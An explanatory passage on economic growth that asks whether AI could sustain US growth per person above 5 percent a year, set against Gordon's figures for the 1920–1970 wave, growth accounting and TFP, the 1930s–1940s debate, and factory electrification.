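# Could AI raise economic growth per person above 5 percent a year? A comparison with the American technology wave of 1920 to 1970

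## What 5 percent growth per person would mean

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. In the United States, output per person has lately grown by about 2 percent a year. It grew faster between 1920 and 1970, when electricity, the internal combustion engine, telephones, modern chemistry and sanitation spread through the country. In *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (2018), the economist Robert Gordon put growth per person in those years at 2.46 percent a year.

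Predictions differ widely on whether artificial intelligence (AI) could beat that pace. The most cautious economists expect AI to add a fraction of a percentage point a year to growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists much higher predictions, of 10 to 15 percent from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and of 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Moll and Imas's own rough baseline is 4 to 5 percent for the next 10 to 15 years.

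Five percent annual growth per person is a useful threshold because it is about twice the pace of the 1920–1970 wave but far below the boldest forecasts. Sustained growth above it would be new for the United States. People who argue about such numbers often mean different things by "growth", and defining the term resolves some of the disagreement.

### The basic measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Including only final goods avoids double counting, since the price of a loaf of bread already includes the price of the flour. Real GDP is GDP adjusted to remove the effect of rising prices. Growth per person, also called per-capita growth, is the yearly percentage rise in real GDP per person.

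*Real Gross Domestic Product*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, gives American output in 2024 as 23.3 trillion dollars at 2017 prices. The estimates in the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) imply about 340 million residents in mid-2024, so output per person was roughly 68,500 dollars. This average would be the same if most of the money went to a few people.

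Output per person depends on how much people produce in an hour of work and on how many hours they work. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. (Gordon uses hours in the whole economy, whereas the productivity figures that newspapers usually quote cover the business sector alone.) Since output per person is output per hour multiplied by hours per person, the growth rates add:

growth of output per person = growth of output per hour + growth of hours per person

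The sum is exact for continuously compounded rates and very close for ordinary yearly ones. In Gordon's figures for 2006 to 2016, output per hour grew by 0.97 percent a year, but hours per person fell by 0.62 percent a year, so output per person (here, per person aged 16 or over) grew by only 0.35 percent a year.

The second term, hours per person, also has a ceiling. It can rise for a while, as it did when American women entered paid work in large numbers, but the hours in a day are limited and the population is ageing. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects 2.7 Americans aged 25 to 64 for each one aged 65 or over this year, and 2.2 in three decades. So sustained growth of 5 percent per person would have to come almost entirely from output per hour. If hours per person kept falling as they did in 2006–2016, output per hour would have to grow by about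 5.6 percent a year. If AI displaced workers who did not find new jobs, output per hour would have to grow faster still to make up for the lost hours.

What raises output per hour? Economists break it down by growth accounting, which splits output growth into the parts due to more labour, more capital, better education and a remainder. A rise in the machines, buildings and equipment available per hour worked is capital deepening. The remainder, the growth that measured inputs do not explain, is total factor productivity (TFP). A bakery that buys a second oven for the same staff has deepened its capital. If it finds a way to get more bread out of the same oven, staff and hours, its TFP has gone up. Written for output per hour, with *a* for the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, the split is:

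growth of output per hour = *a* × growth of capital per hour + contribution of education + growth of TFP

Economists use TFP as a proxy for innovation, but they calculate it as what is left over after measuring the other terms, so it also includes any errors in those measurements.

Capital's share of income in rich economies has long been about a third. At that share, capital deepening alone would raise output per hour by 5 percent a year only if capital per hour grew by 15 percent a year, which means doubling the country's equipment and buildings per hour of work about every five years. In practice, each extra machine per worker also tends to add less than the last. On the usual accounting, a 5 percent economy therefore needs either a great deal of TFP growth or a change in how capital and labour combine, so that capital can produce more on its own.

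### What compounding does to small differences

Each year's growth builds on the growth of earlier years, so at a rate of *g* percent a year, output per person after *n* years is (1 + *g*/100)^*n* times its starting level. The table shows the results for the recent American pace, Gordon's figure for 1920–1970 and three faster rates. The last column shows how long each rate would take to repeat the whole rise of 1920–1970.

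| Growth per person, per year | Years to double | Multiple after 10 years | Multiple after 50 years | Years to repeat the 1920–1970 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 61 |
| 2.46% | 28.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 50 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.6 | 11.5 | 25 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 | about 1,080 | 8.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | about 500,000 | 4.6 |

Fifty years of growth at 2.46 percent would raise GDP per person from 68,500 dollars in 2024 to about 231,000, while growth at 5 percent would raise it to about 786,000. The fifty-year entries for 15 and 30 percent are mostly a warning, because multiples that large are hard to interpret. A forecast of 30 percent growth makes sense only for a fairly short period, and anyone who makes one should explain when that period would end.

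For this reason, Moll and Imas recommend first predicting how much richer a country will be in 15 years and then calculating the annual growth rate. Someone who thinks Americans will be twice as rich by then, which most people would call a bold prediction, is predicting growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

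Growth will not jump to a new rate overnight, so faster growth later has to make up for any slow years at the start. Suppose growth per person stays at 2 percent for five years while firms work out what to do with AI. To average 5 percent over the full ten years, growth per person would then have to be about 8.1 percent a year in the second five. The claim that growth will average 5 percent over the coming decade is therefore stronger than the claim that it will reach 5 percent by the mid-2030s.

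AI could make output per person grow faster than it did in the 1920–1970 wave and still have a smaller total effect. Ten years of 5 percent growth would raise output per person by 63 percent, a rise that took about twenty years during the wave. But output per person rose 3.4-fold over the whole wave, and matching that would take 25 years of 5 percent growth.

### Why one good year is not enough

American growth per person exceeded 5 percent in 2021, when shops, restaurants and factories were reopening after the pandemic shutdowns. FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita*, which carries official figures from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, shows a rise of 5.8 percent that year after a fall of 2.6 percent in 2020. Growth over the two years averaged 1.5 percent, which is below the normal pace, and in the next three years it was 1.9, 2.0 and 1.9 percent. The 2021 figure is not evidence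 that the economy had become capable of faster growth.

Quarterly figures are even easier to misread. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September 2026, after 2.2 percent in the quarter before. An annual rate shows how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Output in the quarter itself rose by about 1.1 percent, according to the Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The agency first estimated the annual rate at 3.4 percent, and a revision to software prices accounts for much of the difference.

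Such rates also vary widely from quarter to quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts a rise from 0.1 percent at the start of 2025 to 4 percent one quarter later, then a fall to 0.2 percent at the end of that year. Growth per person in the third quarter, compared with the same quarter a year earlier, was only 1.8 percent in FRED's October 2026 update. That update came before the revision, which would raise the figure to about 2 percent.

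Averaging over ten years removes most of this noise, but some remains if the endpoints are badly chosen. American output per person more than doubled between 1933, the bottom of the Great Depression, and 1943, when the country was running a war economy. Growth averaged well above 5 percent a year, but much of it came from idle people and factories going back to work. To avoid counting such a recovery as progress, Gordon measures between years with roughly the same unemployment rate, and a test of AI needs to do the same.

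Several Asian countries have grown by more than 5 percent a year per person for decades, largely through catch-up growth, the fast growth open to a poorer country that adopts technology already in use elsewhere. A frontier economy already uses the best available technology, so it has to rely on new ideas to grow. The United States has been in roughly that position since 1920. The records of China and South Korea show that a society can absorb change that quickly, but they are weaker evidence that new inventions can arrive fast enough to sustain such growth at the frontier.

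"Sustained growth above 5 percent" here means that real GDP per person in a frontier economy such as the United States rises by more than 5 percent a year on average for a decade or more, measured between two years of similar unemployment. A single rebound year or boom quarter does not meet this standard. AI could do a great deal of good without raising growth that much.

### From total GDP to growth per person

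Forecasts for AI usually concern total GDP, while the benchmark of 2.46 percent is per person. The conversion is a subtraction:

growth per person ≈ growth of total GDP − growth of population

Growth per person is approximately real GDP growth minus population growth. In 2021, for example, real GDP rose by 6.1 percent and, according to the Census Bureau, the population grew by 0.2 percent. The difference, 5.9 percent, is within a tenth of a percentage point of the official figure for growth per person.

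Population growth, which is subtracted from total economic growth to get growth per person, is currently small and falling. According to the Census Bureau, the American population grew by 1.0 percent in the year to July 2024 and by 0.5 percent in the year to July 2025, mainly because net immigration fell by more than half. The Congressional Budget Office expects population growth to average 0.3 percent a year over the next decade and 0.1 percent from 2037 to 2056. *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056 (May 2026)* (2026), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, starts a little higher, at 0.47 percent in 2026, and falls to 0.08 percent. All these projections depend heavily on immigration policy, but they differ by only a fraction of a percentage point, which is small compared with the disagreement about AI's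 effect on growth.

At the latest measured rate of population growth, a forecast of 5 percent for total GDP is a forecast of 4.5 percent per person. With the Congressional Budget Office's average for the coming decade it becomes 4.7 percent. To average 5 percent per person over that decade, total GDP would have to grow by about 5.3 percent a year. The correction hardly touches a forecast of 30 percent, but close to the line it can change the answer. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent, read as growth of total GDP, comes to about 3.7 to 4.7 percent per person, just under the line. (Definitions of explosive growth usually refer to world output, and there the figure to subtract is the growth of world population.)

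Subtracting population growth matters more when comparing a forecast with the past. Between 1920 and 1970 American GDP grew by 3.71 percent a year and the population by 1.25 percent, so GDP per person grew by about 2.5 percent. With the population now growing by 0.3 percent a year, total GDP growth of just under 2.8 percent would match that rate per person. A forecast of 3 percent total growth therefore implies faster growth per person than during the wave, although total GDP would grow more slowly.

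## How Gordon measured the growth of 1920 to 1970

Gordon's 2.46 percent a year comes from a table that builds growth per person out of output, hours worked and population. He takes the growth of real GDP and subtracts the growth of total hours, which leaves output per hour. He then divides the growth of hours between population growth and the change in hours per person. His figures for three periods, in percent per year, are these:

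| | 1920–1970 | 1970–2006 | 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (real GDP) | 3.71 | 3.17 | 1.35 |
| Total hours worked | 0.89 | 1.42 | 0.38 |
| Output per hour | 2.82 | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| Population | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| Hours per person | −0.36 | 0.00 | −0.62 |
| Output per person | 2.46 | 1.75 | 0.35 |

From 1920 to 1970, output grew by 3.71 percent a year and hours worked by 0.89 percent, so output per hour grew by 2.82 percent. Hours grew more slowly than the population, so hours per person fell by 0.36 percent a year. Output per person therefore grew by 2.46 percent a year (2.82 minus 0.36).

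Americans therefore took part of the wave's gains as time off. The average working week in manufacturing was a little over 60 hours in the late nineteenth century, under 50 after the First World War and under 40 after the Second, according to *One Hundred and Fifty Years of American Growth*, the Merchants and Mechanics blog's summary of Gordon's 2016 book. If hours per person had held steady, the same productivity growth would have raised output per person by 2.82 percent a year.

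After 1970, growth in output per hour fell by more than a percentage point. Output per person slowed less, because women were entering paid work and hours per person stopped falling. After 2006, growth in output per hour fell again, and hours per person fell too, mostly because the baby-boom generation had begun to retire.

### Which population the table divides by

Gordon's population row counts everyone before 1950 and only people aged 16 and over from 1950 onward. The 1920–1970 column therefore mixes the two definitions, while the later columns use only the narrower one.

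The choice matters most after 1970, when the adult population grew faster than the total population. The United States had about 106 million residents in 1920, 205 million in 1970 and 298 million in 2006. Dividing Gordon's output by all residents gives growth per person of about 2.4 percent a year for 1920–1970 and about 2.1 percent for 1970–2006. On that basis, growth per person slowed by only about a quarter of a point after 1970, compared with 0.7 points in the table.

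The same change explains a small mismatch with Gordon's book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (Gordon, 2016), an article that summarises the book, reports that between 1920 and 2014 output per hour grew by 2.26 percent a year and output per person by 2.11 percent. Chaining the columns of the 2018 table up to 2014 gives almost the same growth in output per hour, 2.25 percent, but only 2.0 percent for output per person. Counting all residents raises the figure for output per person to 2.1 percent, so the book's figures fit a count of the whole population, unlike those in the 2018 table.

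Forecasts of GDP per person also divide by all residents, so strictly they should be compared with a historical figure of 2.4 percent rather than 2.46. The difference is too small to affect a comparison with 5 percent, but it would matter to someone who used the table to argue that growth per person had collapsed by 2006.

### Splitting output per hour into capital, education and TFP

The table stops at output per hour. To find out how much of that growth came from innovation, economists start from a production function, a formula that relates a country's output to the inputs it uses. In the version that Merchants and Mechanics set out, with *a* again standing for capital's share of income, it reads:

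Y = M × K^*a* × (Q × H)^(1 − *a*)

Here Y is real GDP, K is the stock of buildings, machines and equipment, and H is the number of hours worked. Q is the average skill of an hour's work. If an engineer is twice as productive as a mechanic, an hour of the engineer's time counts as two of the mechanic's. M is TFP. The two exponents add up to 1, so a country that doubled both its capital and its hours would double its output.

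Two rules convert this into growth rates. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, and raising something to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power. With small letters for growth rates, the formula becomes:

y = m + *a*k + (1 − *a*)(q + h)

Subtracting h from both sides turns output into output per hour. On the right, h is the same as *a*h + (1 − *a*)h, so the subtraction removes hours from the labour term and turns capital into capital per hour:

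y − h = m + *a*(k − h) + (1 − *a*)q

This is the earlier growth accounting equation, with education's contribution written as labour's share times the growth of skills, (1 − *a*)q.

Economists usually estimate *a* from how national income is divided between owners and workers. Block (2022) points out in *Technology and Productivity* that this assumes competitive markets pay each input according to what it contributes. Block also notes that Gordon's skills term is an index of educational attainment from the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz.

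Gordon applies the equation to three periods and charts the results, but labels only the totals. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) gives the matching TFP values. Subtracting TFP from each total leaves the combined contribution of capital deepening and education.

| Percent per year | 1890–1920 | 1920–1970 | 1970–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
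| Output per hour | 1.50 | 2.82 | 1.62 |
| TFP | 0.46 | 1.89 | 0.64 |
| Capital deepening and education | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| TFP as a share of the total | 31% | 67% | 40% |

In the 1920–1970 wave, output per hour grew 2.82 percent a year, with TFP contributing 1.89 points and capital and education 0.93. Capital and education contributed about one point a year in all three periods, and slightly less during the wave than before or after it. Gordon concludes that faster innovation accounts for all of the extra growth. Between 1890–1920 and 1920–1970, TFP growth in fact rose slightly more than growth in output per hour, by 1.43 points compared with 1.32. He describes TFP growth in the wave as almost triple the rate in the other two periods, which is correct for 1970–2014, but it was four times the 1890–1920 rate.

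The 0.93 also limits how much capital deepening there can have been. Even if education had contributed nothing, capital per hour would have grown only 3.1 percent a year, assuming a capital share of 0.3. For capital deepening alone to produce 5 percent growth, capital per hour would have to grow about 15 percent a year.

The line between capital and innovation is less clean than the arithmetic suggests, because innovation gives firms a reason to invest. When someone invents a better machine tool, other firms buy it, and their purchases count as capital deepening. Suppose that in the long run capital grows as fast as output. Then k − h equals y − h, and the equation simplifies to:

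y − h = m / (1 − *a*) + q

With a capital share of 0.3, each point of TFP growth eventually adds about 1.4 points to the growth of output per hour. If hours per person held steady and education added nothing, TFP would have to grow by roughly 3.5 percent a year for output per person to grow by 5 percent. If capital and education instead added the same 0.93 points as in 1920–1970, TFP would have to grow by about 4.1 percent. Both rates are roughly twice what Gordon finds for that period.

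Block doubts that anyone can separate the contributions. His example is lean production, the Japanese way of making cars with small inventories, quick changes of model and workers who could stop the line to correct a fault. Japanese factories needed fewer hours per car than American ones, although their equipment and their workers' skills were similar. Block thinks it is arbitrary to credit the difference to capital, labour or technology. Under the equation, it counts as higher TFP, because more output from the same inputs is TFP by definition. His example is a stronger objection to reading TFP as a measure of invention. Better management raises TFP, and so does a surge in demand that leads managers to get more out of the staff and machines they already have. The effect of demand makes TFP growth in the 1930s and 1940s harder to interpret.

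### Growth of 9 percent a year from 1933 to 1944

Unemployment was 5.2 percent in 1920, 5.0 percent in 1970 and 4.6 percent in 2006, the years Gordon used as endpoints. Choosing other dates between 1920 and 1970 can give very different growth rates. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis's historical series, real GDP per person grew about 9 percent a year from 1933 to 1944, reaching about 2.6 times its 1933 level.

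Unemployment in the United States fell from about a quarter of the labour force in 1933 to almost nothing by 1944. The standard unemployment rate was still just under 17 percent in 1936, according to Alt-M's *The New Deal and Recovery, Part 1* (2020), then rose to 19 percent before falling to 14.6 percent. The standard rate counts people on government work-relief programmes as unemployed. The economist Michael Darby proposed counting them as employed, but even on his measure the rate got no lower than 9.1 percent in 1937.

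A recovery like this puts people back to work. It also raises measured TFP by bringing idle factories back into use, which has little to do with invention. A closed factory still counts in the capital stock, so when it closes, output falls but capital does not, and measured TFP falls. When the factory reopens, measured TFP rises again. Bakker and colleagues cite a study by Robert Inklaar and co-authors that separated the effect of idle capacity from that of technology in American manufacturing. It found that idle capacity was the main reason measured TFP fell between 1929 and 1933, and that measured TFP grew much faster than technology did from 1933 to 1937.

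After 1940, mobilisation replaced recovery as the main source of growth. Private investment almost stopped, but the government paid for new factories, and Gordon records that the number of machine tools in American industry doubled between 1940 and 1945. Conscription took men out of the civilian job market, and Higgs's *Wartime Prosperity* adds that some men volunteered only to avoid being drafted, probably into the infantry. GDP includes bombers and artillery shells, so output per person rose steeply even though households could not buy new cars. Output per person then fell by more than a tenth between 1944 and 1946 as war orders stopped.

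Measuring growth between two years of low unemployment removes most of the effect of changes in unemployment. Unemployment was about 3 percent in 1929 and just under 4 percent in 1948. Official figures show that real GDP per person grew by about 2.5 percent a year between those years, the same as the average for the whole wave. The American economy could grow by 9 percent a year when it had millions of idle workers and then a government willing to buy what they made, but an economy near full employment has no such reserve of workers.

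### When TFP growth peaked, and why

TFP growth was unusually fast in the middle of the century, even after allowing for the Depression and the Second World War. On Gordon's decade-by-decade figures, which Merchants and Mechanics reproduces, it rose from the 1900s to the 1940s and then declined to a low in the 1970s. This timing is odd for an account based on late nineteenth-century inventions, because electricity and the internal combustion engine were half a century old by the peak, and the peak coincided with the Depression and the war.

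Gordon argues that both events forced firms to become more efficient. In the 1930s the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of reform and relief, strengthened unions, raised wages and shortened hours, which Gordon says boosted productivity. During the war, firms working at full capacity found better methods by repeating the same jobs.

The standard example is the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers. The number of berths limited how many ships a yard could produce, so builders welded large sections elsewhere and used the berth only for final assembly. They typically laid the next keel within 24 hours of a launch. According to the figures in Merchants and Mechanics, each doubling of the number of ships already built raised the rate of production by about 22 percent. Gordon thinks such lessons spread throughout manufacturing and outlasted the war, because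 people do not forget what they have learned.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, one of Bakker's co-authors, accepts that TFP growth peaked in the second and third quarters of the century. But in his review of the book's numbers, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (Crafts 2016), he finds the claim of a war-driven leap in the 1940s "not persuasive". According to Gordon, Crafts objects that during the war firms spent less on research, publications on new technology declined and investment in highways fell, and that government regulation grew explosively in the 1930s and 1940s. Gordon replied that he stood by his account, pointing to the government-financed factories and the new machine tools, which were more modern than those they supplemented.

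Alexander Field, an economic historian at Santa Clara University, looked for the wartime lessons in manufacturing, where they should be easiest to find. In *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018), he applied the growth accounting equation to manufacturing alone, leaving out the skills term and setting capital's share at 0.3. Between 1929 and 1941, output per hour in the sector grew by 3.22 percent a year while capital per hour hardly changed, so almost all of the growth was TFP.

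Between 1941 and 1948 output per hour grew by only 0.04 percent a year. Capital grew by 3.90 percent a year and hours by 1.94 percent, so capital per hour grew by 1.96 percent. With a capital share of 0.3, that should have raised output per hour by 0.59 percent a year. TFP growth is the remainder, 0.04 − 0.59, or −0.55 percent a year.

Field's later estimates weaken the learning explanation further. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimates that manufacturing TFP fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, and by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945. The wartime figures depend on hard judgements about how to value tanks against cars, but the comparison of 1941 with 1948 mostly avoids this problem because factories were mainly producing civilian goods in both years.

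Field accepts that shipyards and aircraft plants learned quickly, but he argues that much of what they learned had no use after the war. Production of most of these goods had stopped by the end of the war, and many of the new methods were ways to cope with wartime shortages. For example, builders who could not get structural steel held up factory roofs with kiln-dried timber. The war also interrupted learning in the industries that would matter later, above all cars.

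TFP in the private economy outside farming grew by 1.29 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, but the main contributions came from shops and wholesalers, railways, and electricity and gas companies, which the war had deprived of capital. Anyone defending the wartime explanation would have to argue that manufacturing productivity would have fallen even further without the war. That is possible, but it is a much weaker claim than Gordon's.

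Gordon measures the 1940s from 1940 to 1950, so the decade begins with unemployment at 14.6 percent on the standard measure. Some of the growth he credits to the decade was therefore the last stage of the recovery from the Depression, and that recovery was largely complete before the United States entered World War II.

Field dates the fastest progress to the years 1929 to 1941. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Coolidge Review, 2026), he estimates that TFP outside farming and government grew by almost 3 percent a year in that period, while private capital and hours worked barely grew. He attributes some of this growth to factories completing the switch to electric power, and his earlier work also stresses public spending on roads, bridges, tunnels and dams.

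Bakker and colleagues disagree with this date too. They rebuilt the accounts for 1929–1941 with methods close to those that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for later years, and covered farming as well as the rest of the private economy. TFP growth came out at 1.86 percent a year, compared with 1.98 percent in 1948–1960 and 2.21 percent in 1960–1973. So there are three candidates for the peak: the 1930s, the 1940s and the post-war boom. (Their accounts do not cover 1941–1948, so they cannot settle the argument about the war.)

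Much of the gap between 1.86 and almost 3 percent comes from two decisions. Field adjusts for unemployment, which was still 9.9 percent in 1941 on the official measure. He estimates that TFP would have been 5.6 percent higher that year at full employment, which adds nearly half a percentage point a year to growth from 1929 to 1941. Bakker and colleagues reply that counting relief workers as employed lowers the 1941 rate to 6 percent and the correction to 2.1 percent. They would make no correction at all, because manufacturing wages rose 10.6 percent in 1941, which suggests that employers were already short of workers.

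The other decision is which year's prices to use. Statisticians add up cars, bread and haircuts by weighting each by its price, so the growth of the total depends on the year they choose. Modern accounts update the weights every year and link the results in a chain. Gordon's book and Field's more recent work use chained figures for output, which raise measured growth in the 1930s. Bakker and colleagues avoid chained figures for this period, because chaining can create spurious growth when prices swing as widely as they did in the Depression. This sensitivity to prices is a problem for long productivity records in general. An essay in Historical Statistics of the United States (2006) warns that the choice of base year changes the trend, and advises against joining older and newer productivity series.

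William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, independently checked Gordon's results when he reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books. He combined Kendrick's figures for private output up to 1950 with official figures for later years. In his version, the surge during the Depression and war disappears, and TFP growth rises more smoothly into the 1920–1970 period. TFP growth still drops after 1970, and in both his series and Gordon's it is about 0.6 percentage points a year lower than in 1890–1970. The evidence for fast growth over the half-century is much better than the evidence for any particular decade within it, so explanations that depend on the exact decade, such as wartime learning, are shakier.

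### How much of the residual was education

TFP is the part of growth that measured inputs don't explain, so measuring the inputs better tends to shrink it. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow attributed seven-eighths of the growth of American output per hour between 1909 and 1949 to TFP, but he treated every hour of work as equal. John Kendrick, who published the standard record of American inputs and outputs in 1961, allowed for workers moving into better-paid occupations but not for the rising skill of workers within each occupation. He therefore counted a clerk of 1940 who had finished high school the same as a clerk of 1900 who had not.

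That omission was large. In 1900 only 11 percent of Americans aged 14 to 17 were enrolled in high school, and by 1938 the figure was 68 percent. Bakker and colleagues grouped workers in each industry by education, age and sex, and weighted each group by its average wage in the 1940 census. They estimated that the skill of the average worker rose by 0.8 percent a year between 1899 and 1941, compared with Kendrick's estimate of about 0.3 percent. More schooling explains nearly half of the rise, and much of the rest came from workers who left farms for other jobs.

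The revision lowers estimated TFP growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year. In Kendrick's figures, TFP grew 1.7 percent a year in 1899–1941 and accounted for 77 percent of the growth of output per hour. In the revised figures, it grew 1.3 percent a year and accounted for 60 percent. Related work by Crafts and co-authors, which Gordon has welcomed, also reassigns some of the growth of 1941–1947 from TFP to education.

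Subtracting the same 0.4 points from Gordon's 1.89 percent would be a mistake, because his education index already captures some of the effect and his half-century extends to 1970, well beyond the years that Bakker and colleagues re-estimated. They find TFP growth rates close to 2 percent both before and after the war, which suggests that careful treatment of skills does not eliminate the wave's TFP growth. The correction does mean that more of the growth before 1941 came from sending teenagers to high school, a change that a country can make only once.

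These revisions don't change the growth of output per person, only how it is divided among its sources. They do affect how fast innovation must proceed for output per person to grow 5 percent a year. Field's highest estimate of TFP growth for 1929–1941, with chained prices and the adjustment for unemployment, is 2.97 percent a year, below the 3.5 percent that the simplified equation requires. TFP has grown faster in single sectors, such as manufacturing in the 1920s, where it grew 5.12 percent a year according to a figure Field takes from Kendrick. But manufacturing was only about a quarter of the private economy.

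## How electricity, cars, telephones and sanitation raised output

In the 1920s, American factories were switching from steam engines to electric motors, and manufacturing total factor productivity (TFP) was growing by more than 5 percent a year. Electric motors had been in use for decades by then. Cars, telephones and clean water also took decades to reach most of the country after the first working version, and each raised output in a different way.

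The table shows how far these technologies had spread by various dates. The factory figures (1899, 1919 and 1929) come from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), a history of how American manufacturers changed their source of power. The earliest figure for electric light (1899) comes from David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), and the 1940 figure comes from the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. The other figures are rounded official counts.

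| | 1900 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of factory machine power | under 5% | 53% | 78% | – | – |
| Homes with electric light | 3% | 35% | 68% | 79% | nearly all |
| Motor vehicles per 100 households | under 1 | 38 | 89 | 93 | 171 |
| Homes with a telephone | – | 35% | 41% | 37% | 90% |
| Homes with full indoor plumbing | – | – | – | 55% | 93% |

### Electricity and the redesign of factories

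On 4 September 1882, Thomas Edison's company opened the first commercial central power station in the United States, on Pearl Street in New York. It had 59 customers. According to Devine, manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883.

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine drove all the machines by turning shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines. The main shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a main shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped. The machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

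At first, manufacturers replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the old shafts. In some textile mills, one large motor drove more than a thousand looms this way. In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. A few manufacturers put a motor on each machine, which engineers called unit drive, but this became the usual method only in the 1920s.

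Unit drive saved energy because no power went into turning idle shafts, but fuel or purchased electricity usually made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's total cost. A factory that cut its coal use by a quarter, a good result for group drive, therefore reduced its total costs by less than 1 percent.

The larger gains came from changes factories could make once the shafts were gone. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials no longer travelled back and forth across the floor. Overhead cranes could run where the belts had been, and a broken motor stopped one machine instead of a roomful. The U.S. Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told a meeting of engineers that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. He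 was summarising reports from manufacturers who had chosen electric drive, so his figure shows what electrification could achieve but is weaker evidence of the typical gain.

### Why electrification took forty years

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Computers were spreading fast but productivity was growing slowly when the economic historian Paul David wrote *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which offered the dynamo, or electric generator, as a precedent. Electric motors did not supply half of factory power until about 1919, and manufacturing productivity surged in the following decade, some forty years after the Pearl Street power station opened.

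Much of the delay came from firms that already had working steam plants. Because such a firm had already paid for its plant, a new electric factory made sense only if its full cost was lower than the running cost of the old one. A firm building from scratch had no such obstacle. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that many owners fitted motors to their existing equipment, and the old layout limited their gains. The investment boom of the 1920s gave many firms a reason to build new plants, which they could design around unit drive.

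Cheap electricity also came late. In 1909, 64 percent of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves. By 1919, 57 percent ran on electricity from utilities, which had built large steam turbines and joined small local systems into regional ones. David and Wright say factory electrification gained momentum after 1914–1917, when the utilities' prices fell substantially after adjusting for inflation.

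The machines had to change too. Toolmakers had designed lathes and drills to run on belts and pulleys, and Devine thinks that machines designed for their own motors were probably not in wide use until after the First World War. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them for free. Manufacturers also needed advice, but engineers disagreed about the best arrangement, and as late as 1926 one at General Electric recommended group drive for many uses.

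*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) documents some of these obstacles in individual factories, using reports that North Carolina manufacturers sent to the state's labour department between 1905 and 1926. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away. Factories in between were no more likely to have it than the distant ones, because few power lines reached them. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships and sole owners, mostly because they had more capital. Water-powered mills switched more slowly than steam-powered ones, probably because their owners had already invested in waterworks.

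### What electricity added to output

The share of North Carolina's cotton mills that used electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. On average, electrified mills had 12 percent higher TFP than the others, but this could be because better-run mills electrified first. Damron therefore tracked mills over time and compared those that electrified with those that did not. On this measure, electrification raised output per worker by 10 percent and TFP by 9 percent. The two figures are close, so extra machines and power can explain only a little of the gain in output per worker.

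Mills that ran entirely on electricity had much higher output per worker than mills that kept some steam or water power, when each group is compared with mills that had no electricity. Damron found no sign that electrified mills ran more night shifts or made better cloth. The most likely explanation is therefore that the mills rearranged their machines, although the reports do not describe their floor layouts.

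The evidence for the country as a whole is less direct. According to David and Wright, the surge in manufacturing TFP followed three decades of growth below 1 percent a year. TFP growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Factories also needed less capital for each unit of output, reversing a long trend, and this change was correlated with electrification across industries.

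Besides electricity, factories had expensive labour in common. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The First World War interrupted this flow, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than they had been a decade earlier, so employers had good reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of expensive labour and electric power.

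Damron notes that growth accounting studies attribute between a quarter and a half of manufacturing TFP growth in 1919–1929 to electrification. Manufacturing TFP grew 5 percent a year, so electrification contributed roughly 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points of that. Manufacturing was about a quarter of the private economy, so electrified factories directly added perhaps 0.3 to 0.6 points a year to private-economy TFP growth. TFP in the private economy rose only 22 percent over the decade, or about 2 percent a year.

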